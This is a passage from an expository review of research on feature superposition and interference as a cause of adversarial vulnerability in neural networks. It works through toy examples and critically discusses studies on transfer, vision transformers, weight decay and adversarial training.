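In the example with 100 clusters, the fragile network used one neuron for all 50 clusters of a class, although a wide network had room for one neuron per cluster. A network may also have to share dimensions. If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, some features must overlap, and an attacker may be able to exploit the overlap. In this explanation, fragility comes from having too few dimensions, whereas in the overparameterisation account it comes from having too many parameters.

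### Superposition and interference

A layer with $m$ units outputs $m$ numbers for each input, which together form its activation vector $h$. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, assume that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of these vectors. Here a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a floppy ear. If feature $i$ is present with strength $a_i$ and has the direction $v_i$, of length 1, then $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. A later layer can read feature $j$ by projecting $h$ onto $v_j$:

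$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\, v_j^\top v_i.$$

The sum on the right is *interference*, the unwanted contribution of other features. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but a space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ such directions. In *superposition*, a network stores more than $m$ features along directions that overlap.

Interference does little harm on ordinary inputs if most features are absent most of the time. High-dimensional spaces also contain a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, so each overlap can be small. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged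 in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five in a pentagon.

An attacker can create combinations of features that ordinary inputs almost never contain. Suppose a target feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, and the network subtracts 0.3 from the target's reading and sets any negative result to zero. If two of the others are present at strength 1, the interference is 0.2 and the network removes it. But an attacker who raises all 100 by 0.05 adds 0.5 to the reading, and a false signal of 0.2 gets through. Raising only the target by 0.05 would have no effect.

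### Four classes in a plane

Suppose there are four inputs between 0 and 1, each giving the evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. A network compresses the inputs into $h = \sum_i x_i v_i$ and gives class $i$ the score $v_i^\top h$. With only two dimensions, it can use the directions

$$v_1 = (1,0),\quad v_2 = (0,1),\quad v_3 = (-1,0),\quad v_4 = (0,-1).$$

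Any two of these are at right angles or opposite. The network makes mistakes only if at least three inputs are nonzero. If each input is nonzero 10% of the time, independently of the others, that happens in about 1% of the cases where at least one input is nonzero, so the standard error is at most about 1%.

An attacker who wants class 2 to beat class 1 has to raise the margin $(v_2-v_1)^\top h$. Raising $x_i$ by one unit changes this margin by $v_i^\top(v_2-v_1)$. The table compares the network in the plane with a four-dimensional network that gives each class its own dimension.

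| | Two dimensions | Four dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of each input on the margin | $(-1, 1, 1, -1)$ | $(-1, 1, 0, 0)$ |
| Largest shift, $\ell_\infty$ radius $\varepsilon$ | $4\varepsilon$ | $2\varepsilon$ |
| Largest shift, $\ell_2$ radius $\varepsilon$ | $2\varepsilon$ | $1.41\varepsilon$ |
| Weights, counting both layers | 16 | 32 |

In the plane, the attacker can also use the evidence for classes 3 and 4, which should not affect the choice between 1 and 2. For example, the correct class for the input $(0.6, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1)$ is 1. An attack with radius 0.08 can change this input to $(0.52, 0.48, 0.18, 0.02)$. Class 1 still has the most evidence, but in the plane its score is now 0.34 and that of class 2 is 0.46. In four dimensions the scores equal the inputs, so an attacker can change the network's answer only by changing which class is correct. The robust four-dimensional network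 has twice as many parameters as the fragile two-dimensional one.

### Toy networks that reconstruct their inputs

Elhage and colleagues also attacked their reconstruction networks with changes up to a tenth as long as the average input, which they calculated from the known feature directions without a gradient search. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed.

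Gorton and Lewis extend this work with four lines of evidence that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples, and perhaps the main one. The first is that superposition would explain many known facts. For example, adversarial perturbations would look like noise because they activate many unrelated features that happen to overlap with the target. This is weak support by itself, since rival theories explain several of the same facts.

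For their next two lines of evidence, they trained 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, varying how often the features were present. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them per dimension and became more vulnerable. With the attacks of Elhage and colleagues, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. With gradient attacks, vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs, perhaps because each feature then overlaps with only one other.

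Changing how often features are present also changes the inputs under attack, so this experiment does not isolate superposition. Gorton and Lewis trained networks adversarially on the same data, which helps with this problem. These networks stored fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. They were often more robust than their number of features would predict, which suggests that the arrangement of the features also matters.

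The remaining evidence concerns ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, either without attacks or with $\ell_2$ attacks of three sizes. The true features of these networks are unknown, so Gorton and Lewis used *sparse autoencoders*, auxiliary networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild each activation vector from a few of them. With the same number of directions per input, the autoencoders rebuilt activations more accurately for the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. Projected gradient attacks also raised the average number of active directions in the last stage from 126 to 351.

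The autoencoder results are much weaker evidence than the toy-network results. Adversarial training could make activations easier to rebuild without changing superposition, for instance by removing fine detail, and Shi and colleagues point out that the study did not test such confounds. The experiment also changes robustness and looks for an effect on superposition, while the claim is that superposition affects robustness. Gorton and Lewis say that they had no way to change superposition directly in a real network.

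### Predicting which attack will work

The strongest controlled evidence comes from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Their task is a larger version of the example with four classes. Each of $k$ classes has its own group of inputs, and the correct class is the one whose inputs have the largest sum. The network compresses everything into $m$ dimensions with a matrix $W_e$ and reads the score of class $c$ along a direction $w_c$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin of class $b$ over class $a$ by

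$$(w_b-w_a)^\top W_e\,\delta.$$

For a fixed Euclidean length, this is largest when $\delta$ points along $W_e^\top(w_b-w_a)$. Stevinson and colleagues compared this direction with the perturbations that projected gradient descent found. The cosine of the angle between them was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the directions are unrelated. Adding a ReLU to the outputs barely changed the results. A random-search attack that uses no gradients matched less well, with a cosine of 0.55 for 90 classes.

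These matches are less informative than they look, because the best direction in a linear network is the gradient of the margin, and a gradient attack should find it whether or not the class directions overlap. It would find $(-1, 1, 0, 0)$ in the four-dimensional example as reliably as $(-1, 1, 1, -1)$ in the plane. Shi and colleagues likewise note that the formula does not establish that superposition causes the vulnerability.

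The experiments on transfer test the account better. Suppose another network in the plane puts class 4 opposite class 1, and class 3 opposite class 2. Its best attack from class 1 to class 2 is $(-1, 1, -1, 1)$. The attack $(-1, 1, 1, -1)$ shifts the original network's margin by $4\varepsilon$ but leaves this one's unchanged, because the effects of its components cancel. Attacks should therefore transfer only between networks that arrange their features similarly. If one network's directions are a rotation of the other's, the best attacks are identical.

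Stevinson and colleagues used the training data to control how networks arranged their features. Networks tend to place features that often occur together where they interfere little with each other, which leaves fewer good arrangements when inputs are correlated. For each kind of data, the researchers compared 45 pairs of networks trained from different random starting weights. The similarities in the table are for six classes in two dimensions.

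| Evidence for different classes | Similarity of the arrangements | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| Correlated in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Correlated between neighbours in a ring | 0.92 | 98% |

They also gave a network as many dimensions as classes. It learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. An attack counted as successful only if the correct class stayed the same, so one would expect this result from a network that has learned the correct rule.

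Extra dimensions also give a network more capacity, which might instead have explained the improvement. Stevinson and colleagues therefore varied the number of dimensions and the number of classes per dimension separately. The table shows robust accuracy at a radius of 0.2.

| | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
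| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Robust accuracy falls along each row, where the number of dimensions stays the same. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that crowding drives the vulnerability and that extra capacity helps when crowding is equal. The results for one class per dimension do not fit the second part of this conclusion, since the network with five dimensions does worse than the one with two. But it has to distinguish five classes instead of two, so each column compares tasks of different difficulty. Cells with similar numbers of classes are easier to compare. Robust accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five, even though the ten-class task is harder.

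### Image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on photographs by training *vision transformers*, which split a picture into patches and repeatedly combine information from all of them. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores and varied its size. The vectors that turn this layer's activations into scores serve as the class directions, so they didn't need an autoencoder.

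They calculated two profiles for each successful attack, such as one that makes the network answer "car" for a picture of a truck. In this example, the first profile shows how much each class direction overlaps with the difference between the car and truck directions, and the second shows how strongly the change in the pixels pushes towards each class. They then correlated the two profiles over all classes except truck and car, which would match trivially. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, with attacks at a radius of 2/255.

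| Dimensions before the scores | Average overlap of class directions | Correlation of the profiles | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

When the class directions are crowded, their overlaps predict which other classes an attack will disturb. The same trend appeared in a ResNet-50, whose standard accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 97.2% at every size, so the poor accuracy of the narrowest transformers doesn't explain it.

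The last column is a serious problem for the account. Widening the layer from two to ten dimensions removed about four fifths of the overlap, but robust accuracy hardly changed. Attacks overturned about 80% of the correct answers in the narrowest network and about 85% in the widest. If overlap between class directions were the main cause of fragility in these networks, removing most of it should have made them more robust.

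Stevinson and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same figures, that adversarial vulnerability is not just a symptom of low capacity. As the layer widened, accuracy on blurred or noisy pictures rose from 50.2% to 77.2%, in step with standard accuracy, while robust accuracy stayed low. Their conclusion seems right, but the figures also suggest that most of the vulnerability lies somewhere other than the class directions. It could still come from overlapping features in earlier layers, which these experiments do not measure.

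### How a wide network can have few dimensions

A layer can have hundreds of units and still use only a few dimensions. One cause is *weight decay*, a common training method that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, much like a ridge penalty. Suppose a signal passes through two linear layers that multiply it by $a$ and $b$, so its total strength is $s = ab$. For a given $s$, the penalty $a^2+b^2$ is smallest when $a = b = \sqrt s$, where it equals $2s$. The penalty is therefore proportional to the strength, as in the LASSO, and tends to remove weak directions instead of just shrinking them.

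Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 without the narrow layer, using different amounts of weight decay. They defined the effective dimension as the number of directions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the activations. With 384 units throughout, the effective dimension fell from 29 to 6 as weight decay rose from 0.1 to 2.0. Ten classes need nine dimensions to be as far apart as possible, so with only six, some classes must be closer together. The correlation between the two profiles rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

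These networks all have the same number of parameters, so the difference comes from training. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that standard penalties may create vulnerabilities. If so, a penalty strong enough to stop a network from fitting noise could also make its features overlap. However, the correlation describes the form of the attacks, not how often they succeed. In the networks with a narrow layer, it changed a lot while robust accuracy did not.

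### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

If superposition makes networks fragile, one might expect adversarial training always to reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this prediction with sparse autoencoders. They calculated each dictionary feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation and defined the effective number of features as

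$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big).$$

Four features with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition.

The effect of adversarial training depended on network size and task difficulty. In networks with one hidden layer trained on MNIST, it lowered $F$ with 8 hidden units and raised it with 512, even when the task had all ten classes. $F$ rose to as much as twice its original value with two classes, but fell by up to 60% in some layers with ten. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deep layers increased up to fourfold. When Bereska and colleagues cut the network to a quarter of its width, the increase in the deep layers disappeared.

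These results contradict the simple form of the account, in which a network becomes robust by storing fewer features. They don't contradict the broader hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability, although Bereska and colleagues say they do. $F$ measures how many features a network uses, not how much their directions overlap in ways that help an attacker, and a wide network may be able to add features without adding such overlap. $F$ also rises when existing features become more equally active, even if the network adds no new ones. Bereska and colleagues treat it as a way to compare networks measured under the same conditions, not as a literal count.

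Gorton and Lewis found signs of less superposition in robust ResNet-18s, while Bereska and colleagues found more effective features in the deep layers of theirs. The studies used different measures, but the datasets may also explain part of the disagreement. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so the same architecture has much less spare capacity on ImageNet. Adversarial training should reduce the number of features in that case, according to the pattern that Bereska and colleagues report.

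Elimadi (2026) proposes in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that adversarial training discards non-robust features, leaving fewer to store. He used the same toy networks as Gorton and Lewis but multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. At all four sparsity levels he tried, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At two of these levels, an ordinary network dropped none.

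The experiment's design makes this outcome almost inevitable. The attacker can change the input by a tenth of its average length, which is more than four times the largest value a weak feature can take, so the network can hardly reconstruct weak features. The experiment still illustrates how the two explanations could work together. Robust training discards information because an attacker can erase it, and fewer features then have to share the same dimensions.

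### Too few dimensions or too many parameters?

A network can have too many parameters for its training data and too few dimensions for its features at the same time. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, or roughly nine for each ImageNet training image, but it computes the scores for 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions. Adding layers would increase the number of parameters but leave the number of dimensions at 512.

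The two accounts also explain the loss of standard accuracy differently. In the linear problem of Raghunathan and colleagues, robust training reduced accuracy because the data left some parameters undetermined, so enough data removed the loss. In the plane with four classes, more data would not remove the interference, because the network would still have only two dimensions. The network could avoid the interference by dropping classes 3 and 4, but it would then misclassify about half of all inputs. With four dimensions, it could be both accurate and robust. Gorton and Lewis likewise conclude that if superposition is a primary cause of adversarial examples, any network of fixed size has to give up some of what it can represent to become robust. This is close to Nakkiran's explanation, in which the model has too little capacity.

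Making layers wider should then make networks more robust, as long as the number of features stays the same. Wider networks were somewhat harder to fool after ordinary training, but they remained fragile. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that superposition persists in large models because they also represent more features, especially in language, where many useful features are rare.

When Yang and colleagues trained on the test pictures too, a standard architecture could handle all 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, which is harder to reconcile with a shortage of dimensions. Its much worse results on pictures left out of training look more like a failure to generalise than a result of too few dimensions. A network might need more features for all possible pictures than for those 60,000, but the superposition experiments do not show that it does.

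Networks can also be fragile without superposition. The two-feature classifier that Ilyas and colleagues analysed was fragile even though it had a separate weight for each feature and no overlap. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for fragility, and say that it may be the main cause where capacity is scarce and matter less elsewhere. Most of the evidence comes from networks with scarce capacity, either toy networks or classifiers with an artificially narrow layer. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet established how common the mechanism is in deep networks generally.

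### Is low rank the real cause?

Some of the same facts have a simpler explanation. The *rank* of a weight matrix is the number of independent directions that pass through it, and its *singular values* measure how much it stretches them. Stevinson and colleagues cite Savostianova and colleagues (2023) and Barsbey and colleagues (2026), who link low-rank matrices to adversarial vulnerability. These two groups attribute the vulnerability to very large singular values and *poor conditioning*, meaning that the matrix stretches some directions far more than others. An attacker can then make a small change in a direction that the network amplifies.

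For Euclidean attacks, stretching explains the difference between the two four-class networks as well as feature packing does. The matrix that compresses four inputs into the plane has two singular values, both equal to $\sqrt2$, while in four dimensions all the singular values are 1. The attacker's advantage in the plane is also a factor of $\sqrt2$.

Stevinson and colleagues reply that rank doesn't determine which attack will work. In their example, two networks each place three classes in a plane, and both use the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ for classes 1 and 2.

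| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of class 3 | $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ | $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ |
| Singular values | $\sqrt2$ and 1 | $\sqrt2$ and 1 |
| Effect of each input on the margin of class 2 over class 1 | $(-1, 1, 0)$ | $(-1, 1, -\sqrt2)$ |
| Largest shift, $\ell_2$ radius $\varepsilon$ | $1.41\varepsilon$ | $2\varepsilon$ |

Both networks have the same rank and the same singular values, but an attacker can use the evidence for class 3 only in network B. Predicting an attack therefore requires knowing how the features are arranged, as well as how many dimensions they share and how much the matrix stretches them.

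The example does not show that arrangement matters more than rank for the overall robustness of a trained network. An experiment could test this by fixing the last layer's rank and singular values, varying the arrangement of the class directions, and comparing robust accuracy after training. In the vision transformers, rank and overlap changed together as the layer widened, but robust accuracy did not change much. This result counts equally against explanations based on that layer's rank and those based on its interference.
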